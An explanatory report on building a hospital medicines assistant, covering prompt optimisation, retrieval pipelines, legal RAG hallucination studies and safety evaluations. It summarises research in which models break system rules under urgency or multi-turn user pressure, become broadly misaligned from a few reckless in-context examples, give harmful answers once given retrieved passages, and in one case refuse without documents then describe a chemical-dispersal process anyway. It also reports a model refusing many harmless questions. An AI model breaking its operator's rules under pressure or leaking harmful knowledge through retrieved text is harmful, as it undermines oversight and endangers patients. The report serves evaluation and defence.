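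These limits apply to instructions that the model must follow all at once. Any one question involves only a few of the rules in a 300-rule dosing rulebook, so the rulebook does not count as 300 simultaneous instructions. The hospital should count the instructions that apply to every answer, keep them to perhaps ten, and use software for tasks it does perfectly, such as checking that an answer includes a unit.

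### From Medprompt to automatic improvement

*Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?* (2023), a paper from Microsoft researchers, reported that GPT-4, a general model, outperformed medically tuned models when prompted with a method called Medprompt. Many people had assumed that a general model could not match one trained on medical text. For each exam question, Medprompt searched for similar solved questions to use as examples. The examples included reasoning that GPT-4 had written, which led the model to reason before answering. The model then answered several times with the answer options shuffled, and Medprompt used its most common choice. This method made 27 percent fewer errors than the best medically tuned models on MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, and led on all nine datasets in its suite. Some of the lead may have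 come from GPT-4 itself, because the medically tuned models were built on different base models.

A year later, *From Medprompt to o1* (2024) revisited these techniques with o1, an OpenAI model trained to reason before answering, and found that the model gained less from them. That makes sense, since training had already supplied one of the three components. A prompt can still give such a model information it can't work out, such as the hospital's rules and preferred answer format.

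Developers can also automate the search for a better prompt. GEPA, which Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, introduced, has a language model revise the prompt in response to its failures. Applied to the hospital's 400 diagnostic questions, it would work like this:

1. Divide the questions into a learning set and a selection set, and score the starting prompt on the selection set.
2. Choose a prompt from the pool, run it on a few learning questions, and record the answers, the scores and any written comments on what went wrong.
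3. Show a language model the prompt and this record, and have it write a revised prompt.
4. Run the revision on the same few questions and discard it unless it scores higher.
5. Score a surviving revision on the whole selection set, add it to the pool and go back to step 2.
6. When the budget runs out, keep the prompt with the best average on the selection set.

In step 2, GEPA chooses among the prompts that do best on at least one selection question, rather than always taking the one with the best average. It favours prompts that lead on many questions, but also keeps those that solve an unusual problem and are mediocre elsewhere. On four tasks with Qwen3 8B, a small open-weight model, GEPA raised the average score by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 when each revision started from the current best prompt.

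Agrawal and colleagues also compared GEPA with reinforcement learning on the same model:

| Task | Before | Reinforcement learning | GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that need several documents | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 |
| Following precise instructions | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 |
| Checking claims against documents | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 |
| Getting outside help without revealing private data | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 |
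| Competition mathematics | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 |
| Mixed mathematics | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 |
| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 54.9 |

Reinforcement learning used 24,000 trial runs per task and GEPA about 3,900 on average. One reason is that GRPO, the reinforcement learning method, learns only from a score, whereas GEPA can use a comment such as "right dose, but for the wrong ward". GEPA gained most where a prompt could describe a better strategy, such as searching for what the first search missed. It did worse than GRPO on competition mathematics, which probably depends more on skill that instructions cannot supply. The comparison covers one small model and one training budget, so it does not show that prompts beat training in general.

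Gains were smaller in later tests. In *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026), GEPA raised a DeepSeek reasoning model's score on a set of mathematics problems from 85.2 to 90.8 percent, while a handwritten prompt gave no significant improvement. Part of the gain came from specifying the form of the answer, such as exact values instead of decimals. The result comes from a single run of GEPA, and another run might find a better or worse prompt. In *Reinforced Agent* (2026), a prompt about 4.5 times as long as the handwritten one raised scores on two measures by 1.5 and 2.8 points. GEPA uses most of its trial runs to score candidates on the selection set, and two successors, *AdaGEPA* (2026) and *Explore More, Validate Less* (2026), look for ways to use trial runs more efficiently.

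The hospital could adopt a precaution from *MAS-PromptBench* (2026), which keeps the old prompt unless the new one scores higher on the selection set, and then tests the chosen prompt on separate questions. The hospital could use its 400 locked questions for that test. A pharmacist should also read the chosen prompt. One that GEPA wrote for questions about Wikipedia articles included a tip about finding the population of Madeira in 2011. The hospital's prompt might similarly include a dose copied from a failed question, which would stay there after the committee changed the rule.

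The same search can find harmful wording. Agrawal and colleagues had GEPA add irrelevant remarks to a prompt for competition mathematics, without changing the task or the required answer format. Remarks about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins cut GPT-5 Mini's accuracy from 76 to 10 percent. In most responses, the model copied the placeholder from the format instruction instead of filling in its answer. Few people would write such a prompt by accident, but one that many departments have added to over several years could contain similarly disruptive text.

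### When users press against the rules

The assistant's users will sometimes ask for things that the system prompt forbids. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) gave 32 model configurations a system rule and a conflicting user request. They kept to the rule 84.6 percent of the time on average, but the choice of model matters a great deal, since GPT 5.4 scored 98.3 percent and Qwen 3 235B scored 60.4. Models were slightly more likely to break a rule when the conflict was indirect, as when the system prompt banned the word "example" and the user asked for "a couple of examples". They also did poorly at retaining required details, averaging 68.7 percent. The hospital should therefore test what happens when a nurse asks for the dose without the warnings.

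Better wording helps models follow a rule. On requests that directly conflicted with the rule, average compliance rose from 78.3 to 93.2 percent when the prompt also closed loopholes and told the model to ignore attempts to override the rule. Compliance fell to 85.0 percent when the prompt also prescribed a particular refusal. The model then had to both keep the rule and give the prescribed reply, so some of the lower scores may reflect only a missing phrase. The hospital's scorer should therefore accept any clear abstention.

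Each of those tests used a single user message. In *Models Recall What They Violate* (2026), users pressed the models over several turns, and seven models broke constraints that they could still recall. The rates ranged from 7.9 to 93.4 percent according to one AI judge and from 42.1 to 98.7 percent according to another. The exact figures are therefore doubtful, but by both judges' ratings some models broke constraints most of the time.

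Urgency seems especially effective at persuading agents to break rules, and many requests on a hospital ward at night really are urgent. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) tested whether agents would follow rules when employees tried to talk them out of it. When the agents had no mandate to resist such pressure, appeals to urgency brought every model's compliance with the rules close to zero. With a mandate, GPT-OSS-120B followed the rules in only 63 or 45 percent of urgent cases, depending on the size of the fine for breaking them, though it almost always followed them under other kinds of pressure.

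Making the model read the rule again may not be enough. In *BABA-Bench* (2026), agents acting on behalf of patients read the instructions on consent in 76 percent of runs but often broke them anyway. Most of these failures recurred when the same model repeated the same case, so testing can at least find them. In *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness*, Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025) improved compliance considerably by fine-tuning models on realistic system prompts. A hospital that prefers not to train a model can choose one that already complies well and have software block any dose that does not appear in the cited rule.

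### A safety policy in the input or in the weights

Many organisations add a second model, called a guard, to check questions or answers against a safety policy. Developers traditionally build one by labelling thousands of examples and training a classifier on them. The policy reaches the classifier only through the labels, so changing it requires new labels and more training. In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open-weight models that take the policy as part of their input. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that developers can revise the policy without retraining and can read the model's reasoning to see how it reached a decision.

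OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports that the larger model, when given several policies at once, judged content correctly under all of them in 46.3 percent of cases, compared with 32.5 percent for the general model it was fine-tuned from. Some of the improvement therefore came from fine-tuning, but it taught the model to apply whatever policy it receives. Good general models may now need little such training. In *AdaGuard* (2026), Gemma 4 26B, which had no special training as a guard, scored 90.3 on a combined measure of missed violations and false alarms, close to the 90.5 scored by gpt-oss-safeguard-20b.

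A trained classifier still has advantages in accuracy and speed. OpenAI found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can be more accurate than a model that reads a policy, and *LPG* (2026) found that guards that reason in writing were more than ten times slower. OpenAI uses both, running a small, fast classifier first and sending only the relevant content to the model that reads the policy. A written policy suits the hospital better because it has few labelled violations and its rules change every month. It could still train a classifier for a stable and common problem, such as staff pasting patients' names into questions.

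### Does prompting preserve prior behaviour?

Prompting does not change a model's weights, so removing the prompt restores the original model exactly. But staff use the model with the prompt in place, and the prompt can change its behaviour in ways nobody intended.

The clearest evidence comes from Liu, Wang and colleagues, who put eight examples of reckless advice about money or sport in the input and then asked about other subjects. Researchers had first seen such narrow examples cause broad misconduct in fine-tuned models. When the advice appeared as earlier answers for the model to continue, a preview version of Gemini 3.1 Pro gave harmful or otherwise misaligned answers to about 30 percent of questions unrelated to money, sport or other risks, compared with about 1 percent when the same advice appeared as documents to consult. Grok 4.1 showed a smaller effect, and GPT-5.5, Claude Opus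 4.8 and Qwen3.5 showed none.

In Gemini, the financial examples had the strongest effect when there were two to eight of them, about as many as the hospital plans to use. Harmless examples of the same length had no such effect, even when the model was told to continue in the same manner. Examples that pharmacists have written and checked should therefore be fairly safe. Copying examples automatically from old conversations would be riskier, because an overworked colleague may have given a careless answer. A system message telling the model to treat the supplied text as untrusted evidence removed the effect in the cases tested, but the hospital cannot use that message for examples it wants the model to imitate.

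Ordinary instructions can also displace the model's earlier behaviour. For example, an assistant may be told to abstain whenever no rule applies. If a user asks how to take opioids from the ward unnoticed, it might reply that no rule covers this and give the pharmacist's phone extension, where the unadapted model would have refused. The hospital should run its regression test with the complete system prompt. If a behaviour gets worse, the team can remove one part of the prompt at a time and repeat the test until it finds the cause.

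## Adapting by retrieval: the steps and where errors enter

In the hospital example, whose figures are invented, missing knowledge caused 150 of the 247 failures. Retrieval can supply that knowledge. Suppose a nurse types, "Adult on a general ward, eGFR 24, has had 150 mg of tramadol in the last 24 hours. Can she have another 50?" The eGFR is an estimate of how well the kidneys filter blood. Rule 12.3 of the hospital's guidelines, also invented, caps tramadol on general wards at 300 mg in 24 hours. Rule 31.4, in the chapter on kidney disease, halves the maximum for every opioid when the eGFR is below 30. The patient's limit is therefore 150 mg, which she has already reached, so the answer is no. A system that finds only rule 12.3 will probably answer yes and cite that rule correctly in support.

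### Preparing and dividing the documents

The hospital first converts its documents to plain text and divides them into passages, often of a few hundred words. Careless division separates text from the context needed to understand it. Suppose a table of opioid doses runs over two pages under the heading "Theatre recovery". If the software cuts the table at the page break, the second half loses its heading, and a row allowing 400 mg of tramadol seems to apply everywhere. The error shows up as an answer giving a dose that the rulebook lists for other patients.

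The remedy is to store each passage with its headings, its definitions and any rules it refers to. STARA, a research tool for American statutes, works this way. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 1,647 yes-or-no questions about the unemployment insurance laws of the fifty states. It answered 83 percent correctly, compared with 66 or 70 percent (the paper gives both figures) for the best ordinary retrieval system from an earlier test. STARA also has a language model classify every provision that passes a keyword filter, so the improvement cannot be attributed to the added context alone.

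Expired rules also cause errors. Statute books often keep them, and STARA answered one question with a Michigan formula that applied only to benefit years beginning before October 2000. In the hospital, the same problem would produce an answer that was correct last month but no longer is. The safest course is to remove superseded rules from the collection, or to give each passage start and end dates and have software exclude expired passages before the search.

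### Searching by words and by meaning

The system then indexes the passages, usually in two ways. One is a word index, which is used with scoring formulas such as BM25. This standard formula scores a passage by how many of the question's words it contains and gives rare words more weight, so "tramadol" counts far more than "adult".

For a meaning index, an embedding model turns each passage into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers. Its developers have trained it to give texts with similar meanings vectors that point in similar directions. The system does the same to the question and measures how closely the two directions agree:

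cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (|q| |d|)

Here q · d multiplies each number in the question's vector by the matching number in the passage's vector and adds up the results, and |q| and |d| are the lengths of the vectors. A value of 1 means the two vectors point in the same direction.

A word search for "tramadol" and "eGFR" can miss a rule about "opioids" in "renal impairment". A search by meaning can return the rule for codeine instead, because passages about similar drugs have similar vectors. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar mistake by a legal research tool. When asked about the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns mistakes of fact in criminal cases, the tool relied on a source about moral turpitude, an unrelated concept.

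Neither word search nor meaning search is always better. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) tested each with four language models and measured how often answers contained at least one unsupported claim. For GPT-5 on European data protection law, the rate was 20.1 percent with word search and 36.2 percent with meaning search. For Mixtral, an older open-weight model, on a civil code in French, it was 41.1 percent with word search and 13.7 percent with meaning search.

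Many systems therefore run both searches and merge the results. One common method gives a passage 1/(60 + rank) points in each list where it appears and adds the points together. A passage that comes second in one list and fifth in the other scores 1/62 + 1/65 ≈ 0.032, while one that comes first in a single list scores 1/61 ≈ 0.016. This favours passages that both searches found, so an exception that only one search found may drop out.

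A filter can exclude a relevant rule, and the system then confidently reports that no rule exists. STARA's keyword filter saves computing time, but STARA missed 69 laws, 24 of them on two questions where the states' wording varied a lot.

### From search results to an answer

A second model, the reranker, reads the question together with each candidate passage and scores how well they match. This is too slow for a whole collection, so the reranker might take the top 50 passages and keep five. It could drop Rule 31.4 because the rule does not mention tramadol. The answer would then state the general rule correctly but omit its exception.

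Keeping more passages lowers that risk, and strong models seem to handle them well. In *MedMeta* (Ha, Favre and Portet, 2026), models wrote the conclusions of medical meta-analyses, which pool the results of earlier studies. The search covered 25,000 abstracts, including 2,250 from those studies. Gemini Flash 2.5 scored 3.03 out of 5 with five abstracts per search, 3.17 with ten, and 3.16 when the researchers supplied exactly the right abstracts. MedGemma 27B, a smaller medical model, did slightly worse with ten than with five. The differences between five and ten were mostly within the margin of error.

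Irrelevant passages can still lower a model's accuracy. In *TriageRAG*, Varshney and Yadav (2026) gave Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, five retrieved passages per question. Its average accuracy rose from 52.3 to 61.7 percent in medicine but fell from 68.0 to 63.6 percent in computer science. Nearly all the medical gain came from questions based on research literature. In computer science, the model could already answer many of the questions without retrieval, and the passages seem to have interfered. The hospital's local rules are more like the research literature, since the model cannot have learned them.

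Software then assembles the input from the instructions, the passages and the question. Each passage should include its rule number, heading and date. Without them, the model may attach the right dose to the wrong rule or be unable to tell two versions of a rule apart.

The model can also misread a passage it has retrieved. Westlaw's research tool reported that a court had recognised users' rights to content they created in an online game, but the cited passage only described an announcement by the defendant. In such cases the answer is wrong even though the search found the right passage. The hospital should log the passages retrieved for every answer, because otherwise it can't tell this error from a failed search.

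Users can also mislead the model. Das and colleagues had a legal expert write 142 further questions, some containing a false assumption. On data protection law, the six systems tested made unsupported claims in 12 to 54 percent of their answers to these questions.

### One search or several

The nurse's question needs two rules, and a single search using her wording has to find both. If the system finds each rule 90 percent of the time, independently, it finds both 81 percent of the time. If she also asked about an interaction with another medicine, the chance of finding all three rules would be 73 percent.

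A model that searches repeatedly can retrieve rule 12.3 and then, because the eGFR is low, search again for opioids in kidney disease. If further searches recovered half the missing rules, it would find each rule 95 percent of the time and, assuming independence, both about 90 percent of the time. However, a model can also stop searching too early.

Repeated searching is popular, but direct evidence on it is limited. Ha and colleagues' system broke each task into smaller questions and searched for each, but they did not compare this with a single search. Afane and colleagues provide an indirect comparison using LexisNexis's survey tool, Lexis+ AI. It answered 66 percent of 24 questions correctly when it surveyed all fifty states at once, and 83 percent when it took three states at a time. Half of its answers differed between the two approaches.

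More thorough searching takes time. STARA needs about 20 minutes to process five questions for one state, which is fine for a lawyer's survey but too slow for a nurse at a bedside. A faster option for the hospital is a fixed second search. Whenever a question mentions kidney function, age or pregnancy, ordinary software also searches the chapter on that subject.

### How the errors add up

Suppose, with invented figures, that the system finds the necessary passage 90 percent of the time and then uses it correctly 95 percent of the time. Without the passage, the model is still right 40 percent of the time, from general knowledge or luck. The share of right answers is

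0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.40 = 0.855 + 0.040 = 0.895

or 89.5 percent. Of the 10.5 percent that are wrong, 4.5 points come from misused passages and 6.0 from missing ones.

Suppose the system abstains in 80 percent of the cases where the passage is missing. Out of 100 questions, it abstains on 8 and answers 2 without the passage. The share of right answers is 0.855 + 0.02 × 0.40 = 0.863, and the share of wrong ones is 0.045 + 0.02 × 0.60 = 0.057. The table adds two possible improvements to this system.

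| Invented system | Right | Abstains | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers | 89.5% | 0% | 10.5% |
| Abstains in 80% of cases without the passage | 86.3% | 8.0% | 5.7% |
| Abstains as often, and uses found passages correctly 99% of the time | 89.9% | 8.0% | 2.1% |
| Finds the passage every time, and uses it correctly 95% of the time | 95.0% | 0% | 5.0% |

Abstaining removes 4.8 wrong answers and 3.2 right ones per 100. The hospital loses little, because those right answers were not based on any rule. Once the system abstains well, most of the remaining errors are misreadings. A perfect search would end the abstentions but barely reduce the wrong answers. The hospital set limits of 4 ordinary wrong answers and 10 abstentions per 100, and only the system with more accurate reading meets both.

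### When the passages are not enough

Abstaining in 80 percent of these cases is hard because the model has to recognise that something is missing. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines context as sufficient for a question if and only if there is a plausible answer to the question given the information in the context. If the question concerns a 14-year-old and the only passage retrieved is rule 12.3, which covers adults, the context is insufficient.

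The definition does not require the answer to be correct, so a system can apply it before anyone knows the right answer. But this also allows a superseded rule to count as sufficient. So can rule 12.3 without rule 31.4, since "yes, up to 300 mg" is plausible if nothing in the input points to an exception. If rule 12.3 ended with "subject to chapter 31", the input would show that something was missing, which is another reason to keep cross-references when dividing documents.

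Language models can apply the definition fairly well. Gemini 1.5 Pro, given one worked example, agreed with human labels on 93 percent of 115 difficult cases. But judging sufficiency as a separate task is easier than abstaining while trying to help. Joren and colleagues found that models abstained less often once they had retrieved text:

| Model | Abstained without passages | Abstained with passages |
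|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.1% | 52% |
| GPT-4o | 34.4% | 31.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100% | 18.6% |

Part of the fall is desirable, because some of the passages contained the answer. But the models also gave many wrong answers when the text was insufficient. Joren and colleagues suggest that the presence of any related text makes a model more confident. Another possible explanation is that an empty input makes the lack of information obvious, whereas a page about tramadol requires the model to detect that one particular fact is missing. Kousar and colleagues' sheet of dosing facts had a similar effect. Joren and colleagues used models from 2024, so the hospital should measure this on the model it plans to use. It should measure refusals separately, since retrieved text can weaken those too.

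One remedy is a separate check that makes the system abstain whenever the context is insufficient. Joren and colleagues rejected this for general use because models still answered 35 to 62 percent of questions correctly when the text was insufficient. They instead fed the sufficiency label and the model's own estimate of its confidence into a small statistical model that predicts wrong answers, and had the system abstain when the risk passed a threshold, which an operator can adjust. Among the questions the system answered, the proportion it got right rose by 2 to 10 percent. For the medicines assistant, abstaining whenever the context is insufficient is better, because its answers have to come from the rules and a lucky guess is of little use.

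### When a passage contradicts what the model learned

The hospital's rules sometimes differ from the national references the model probably saw in training, and the model must then follow the retrieved passage. Ha and colleagues tested how closely models follow retrieved text. They reversed the factual claims in all the abstracts for each meta-analysis and asked seven models to write the conclusion. The conclusions scored between 0.98 and 1.19 out of 5, compared with 2.55 to 3.16 for the true abstracts. Every model did worse with the false abstracts than with only the title of the meta-analysis, so the false text evidently replaced what the model would otherwise have written.

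The false abstracts could easily override what the models already knew. The low scores from titles alone, 1.3 to 2.1, suggest that the models knew little about these topics, and no true abstract remained to contradict the false ones. Retrieved text may be less likely to override something that appeared thousands of times in a model's training data. When Magesh and colleagues asked a legal tool about the "undue burden" standard for abortion laws, it presented the standard as current, although the Supreme Court had abandoned it in 2022 and all three articles the tool cited discussed the change. The model may have relied on decades of older text, but nobody outside the company can confirm that because the tool is closed.

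The hospital can test for both problems. It changes some doses in a copy of the rulebook to values the model cannot have learned, such as 290 mg instead of 300 mg, and counts how often the model's answers use the changed doses. A model that passes this test will also repeat a typing error in the rulebook, so the hospital needs a second check. Software compares every dose in the rulebook with the national maximum and sends any that exceed it to a pharmacist.

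### Tests of legal research tools

The best-known test of commercial retrieval products is in law. In 2023 and 2024, vendors told lawyers that retrieval avoided or nearly eliminated hallucinations, and LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". Magesh and colleagues tested three products in the spring of 2024. They publicly registered their 202 questions before the study, so they could not pick the ones that made the tools fail. The set consisted of 80 general research questions, 70 about particular jurisdictions or changes in the law, 30 about simple facts and 22 with a false premise.

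The researchers scored every answer by hand, counting it as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support what it said. Another scorer marked a sample of 48 answers and agreed with the first scores on 85 percent of them (kappa = 0.77).

| Product | Right and supported | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
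| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% |

GPT-4 without retrieval hallucinated more often than Lexis+ AI, Westlaw or Ask Practical Law AI. Ask Practical Law AI matched Lexis+ AI's error rate largely by declining to answer or leaving out citations, and its direct answers were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4's. Poor retrieval contributed to 47 percent of Lexis+ AI's hallucinated answers and 20 percent of Westlaw's, so better search would have helped Lexis+ AI more. Reasoning errors contributed to 28 percent of Lexis+ AI's hallucinated answers and 61 percent of Westlaw's.

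These results are out of date, since LexisNexis released a new version soon after the test. The newest independent test of the two companies' tools appears to be Afane and colleagues' study of March 2026, which used the unemployment insurance questions to test the companies' products for surveying state laws. Westlaw AI answered 58 percent correctly and Lexis+ AI 64 percent, while answering yes every time would have scored 50 percent. Westlaw AI often reported laws that did not exist, and Lexis+ AI found only 29 percent of the actual laws. Surveying fifty states is a different task from answering one research question, so comparing the two studies doesn't show whether the products have improved.

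STARA's score rose from 83 to 92 percent when the researchers checked its apparent errors and found 135 laws missing from the answer key, which government attorneys had compiled. The researchers, some of whom had helped build STARA, did not correct the commercial tools' scores in the same way.

Other recent results are more favourable. In October 2025 the benchmarking company Vals AI tested ChatGPT and three smaller legal products on 200 research questions. They matched or beat lawyers on accuracy, according to LawSites' *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025). Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out* points out that the market leaders were absent. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) notes that such evaluations appear slowly and that each covers particular tools on particular tasks at one point in time.

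### What a citation proves

Lexis+ AI linked to real documents, so LexisNexis's slogan could be true in that narrow sense, but the tool described the rule from the California case *Arturo D.* as good law and cited *People v. Lopez*, the case that overturned it. Westlaw's tool cited the Supreme Court decision *Robers v. United States* for the opposite of what the court decided. A public defender interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) said both companies' tools gave reasonable-sounding answers but cited cases that did not support them. Such errors are harder to spot than an invented case because the reader has to open and understand the source.

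Lawyers do not always confirm the output of AI tools. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) describes court filings whose author admitted taking propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them. It also cites a public tracker that lists 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, 1,264 of them from 2026.

Checking whether the evidence supports an answer starts with dividing the answer into claims, each a single statement that could be true or false. A person or a model then compares each claim with the evidence and labels it supported, contradicted or neither. Das and colleagues used this method on eight legal systems and found at least one unsupported claim in 8 to 48 percent of answers. Most of these answers had only one such claim, which a reader can easily miss.

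Long answers give errors more chances. With word search, GPT-5's answers on data protection law made 17.9 claims on average, and only 1.5 percent of its claims lacked support. If those were scattered at random, the share of answers with at least one would be about

1 − 0.985^17.9 ≈ 0.24

or 24 percent. The actual figure was 20.1 percent. A nurse who needs a yes or no is safer with three claims than with eighteen.

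Automatic labels are also unreliable. For the same system on the civil code, Das and colleagues report that 8.3 percent of answers had an unsupported or contradicted claim, but that 16.6 percent had a contradicted one. The first figure should include every answer with a contradicted claim, so some claims must have received different labels in the two measures.

Support also depends on whether the source applies to the case, not only on its wording. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that a legal claim is reliable only if the authority applies in that jurisdiction, on that date and in that kind of proceeding. *Legal Research Bench* (2026) includes part of this in its scoring. Attorneys specify which authorities a correct answer must cite, and an answer fails if it misses any criterion or includes one invalid web address. Vendors have also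 begun to sell support checks. LexisNexis now has one that assesses whether a cited authority supports the proposition, according to a company announcement in Legal Reader's *As Lawyers Face AI Switching Overload*, but the announcement gives no error rate.

In the tramadol case, even a careful check could approve the wrong answer, because rule 12.3 is current, applies to general wards and sets a maximum of 300 mg. The check would catch the error only if it also had rule 31.4. Pharmacists could list the exceptions to each high-risk rule in advance, and software could block any opioid answer for a patient with an eGFR below 30 unless rule 31.4 was in the input.

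## How retrieved text changes a model's safety behaviour

Retrieval can make a model less safe even when the model refuses harmful requests on its own and the retrieved text contains nothing improper. *RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (An, Zhang and Dredze, 2025) found this in most of the models tested. The hospital therefore cannot assume that its model will still refuse harmful requests when it is given the prescribing rules.

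### Safe models with safe passages

In one study, eleven models received 5,592 harmful questions, first without documents and then with the five best-matching paragraphs from Wikipedia. Another model judged whether the answers were unsafe. Eight of the eleven models gave unsafe answers markedly more often when they had the paragraphs. Llama-3-8B's rate rose from 0.3 to 9.2 percent.

The obvious suspect is harmful material in Wikipedia. Two AI judges agreed that at least one paragraph was harmful in 5.3 percent of the retrieved sets. Llama-3-8B answered unsafely 31.5 percent of the time with those sets and 7.9 percent of the time with the rest. Weighting the two rates gives the overall figure:

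0.053 × 31.5 + 0.947 × 7.9 ≈ 1.7 + 7.5 = 9.2

More than four-fifths of the unsafe answers came with passages that had passed the check. GPT-4o's rate of unsafe answers rose from 3.6 percent without documents to 11.4 percent with safe passages, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rose only from 0.3 to 0.7 percent.

An and colleagues read a sample of these answers and found that the model sometimes repurposed harmless text, for example by turning a passage about police tracking vehicles by GPS into advice on evading pursuit. In other cases it added harmful information from its own knowledge, despite instructions to use only the documents. Those instructions seem to have had little effect, since the rate of unsafe answers was almost the same when the model was also allowed to use its own knowledge.

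An and colleagues suspect that safety training does not carry over well to the task of summarising sources. A model learns to refuse direct harmful questions, but a prompt full of relevant passages looks like a request for a summary. Once the model begins to answer, it also uses information from its training that is not in the passages. This is plausible, but they did not test it.

The medicines assistant could repurpose text in the same way. A hospital's policy on controlled drugs has to describe how staff count and record the stock. That text is harmless, but a search would probably return it to someone who asked how to take opioids from the ward unnoticed.

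### Whether the content matters

Yu, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Degradation in AI Agents*, concluded that retrieval reduces a model's safety largely regardless of what it retrieves. They gave five small models access to Wikipedia or the web, and all five refused fewer harmful requests. On one set of requests, Gemma 3 4B refused 98 percent without retrieval and 79 percent with Wikipedia. In a follow-up with Llama 3.2 3B, a single document caused most of the change, and finding about three times as many of the relevant documents made little difference. But the models with retrieval also had instructions to search and summarise, and the researchers did not control for whether a document contained the harmful answer.

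Indira Saravanan and Fraser controlled this by choosing the documents themselves. They asked five open-weight models 346 harmful questions under four conditions: with no passage, with an oracle passage that contained the answer, with passages on the same topic that did not contain it, and with random harmless passages. The table shows how often each model gave the specific harmful information requested.

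| Model | No passage | Oracle | On-topic | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 25.7% | 74.9% | 8.7% | 2.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.4% | 41.3% | 4.3% | 0.3% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 26.0% | 90.7% | 18.8% | 0.9% |
| Phi-4 14B | 10.4% | 41.0% | 12.7% | 3.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 15.9% | 82.9% | 17.3% | 2.3% |

The content of the retrieved text affects safety. With the oracle passage, the models answered about three to six times as many harmful questions as they did without one. Random passages made every model safer, so longer input alone does not explain the loss of safety. Some of the improvement with random passages came from abstentions, because the models were told to answer only from the documents.

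On-topic passages had mixed effects. Three AI judges separately rated whether each answer was harmful, and the majority verdict counted. By this measure, Gemma, Llama and Ministral were about as safe as with no passage, or safer. Phi-4 was slightly less safe, and Qwen gave considerably more harmful answers. Qwen's figures in the table are almost the same with and without on-topic passages, so many of the extra harmful answers probably contained something other than the expected information. In one case, Qwen refused a question about dispersing a chemical agent when it had no documents. Given on-topic documents, it said they did not contain the answer, then described the process anyway.

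These results narrow the earlier explanation, since harmless text on a dangerous topic can lead some models to output harmful knowledge, but retrieval does not generally have this effect. They may also explain part of An and colleagues' result, which came from a real search where some paragraphs that looked safe may have contained part of an answer. Indira Saravanan and Fraser excluded questions whose on-topic passages contained part of an answer. The two studies also used different models and questions, so their results may differ for other reasons.

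It is unclear why Qwen behaved differently, or whether large commercial models would do the same. Indira Saravanan and Fraser did not test them because asking the questions would have broken the providers' terms of service. They ran the benchmark only once and drew every document from Wikipedia. They also excluded specialised advice, including medical and legal advice, because whether it is harmful depends heavily on context.

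That exclusion matters for the hospital because much of the information in its rulebook can be used either to protect patients or to harm them. A warning that two medicines together can stop a patient's breathing helps a nurse give medicines safely, but it can also help someone who wants to hurt a patient. Many of the harmful requests that concern the hospital may therefore resemble the oracle condition, the most dangerous of the four. Pharmacists will have to write these test questions themselves and decide which ones the assistant should answer for staff.

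### When a low harm score is misleading

In An and colleagues' experiment, safe passages did not seem to make Gemma-7B, an older model, less safe. Its rate of unsafe answers was 3.4 percent without documents and 2.2 percent with safe passages. But it also used passages poorly. When the researchers asked 445 harmless questions and supplied passages that contained the answers, Gemma-7B got only 42.5 percent right and refused 22.2 percent, often responding that the passages held nothing relevant. Llama-3-8B got 65.2 percent right and refused 1.1 percent.

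Gemma-7B therefore looked safe partly because it could not use the passages. If the hospital chose a model like this for its low harm score, it would get an assistant that often fails to find the relevant rule in the retrieved text. If the hospital later switched to a model that uses the text better, harmful answers might increase too. Every test of harmful requests therefore needs a matching set of harmless questions that the same documents answer.

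A model can be better at reading retrieved text without being less safe. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest accuracy on the harmless questions, 77.8 percent, and was also the safest model with retrieval.

### Models that decide when to search

A search agent is a model that decides whether to search and what to search for. *SafeSearch* (Zhan, Budiman-Chan and colleagues, 2025) compared such agents with a setup that searches automatically for every question, using 313 harmful requests and Wikipedia as the search source. The table shows how often each gave harmful answers.

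| Model | No search | Automatic search | Search agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 31.3% | 70.4% | 52.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 14.3% | 51.0% | 27.3% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 8.8% | 17.3% | 7.9% |
| Mistral-NeMo 8B | 1.9% | 11.4% | 11.2% |

All four models were most harmful with automatic search, probably because an agent can decline to search. The largest Qwen model was about as safe when it acted as an agent as when it had no search. The medicines assistant would normally use automatic search, so the middle column is more relevant to its risks.

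There is less evidence on frontier models. Takehi, Hachiuma and colleagues (2026), in *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically*, tested eleven models on harmful requests that came with an image. All of them refused less often when they could use tools, such as those for zooming in on the image or reading its text. The share of harmful requests that the model failed to refuse rose from 14.6 to 16.8 percent for GPT-5.4, from 20.8 to 25.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.7, and from 27.1 to 31.4 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These tools do not search documents, so the figures may not apply to retrieval.

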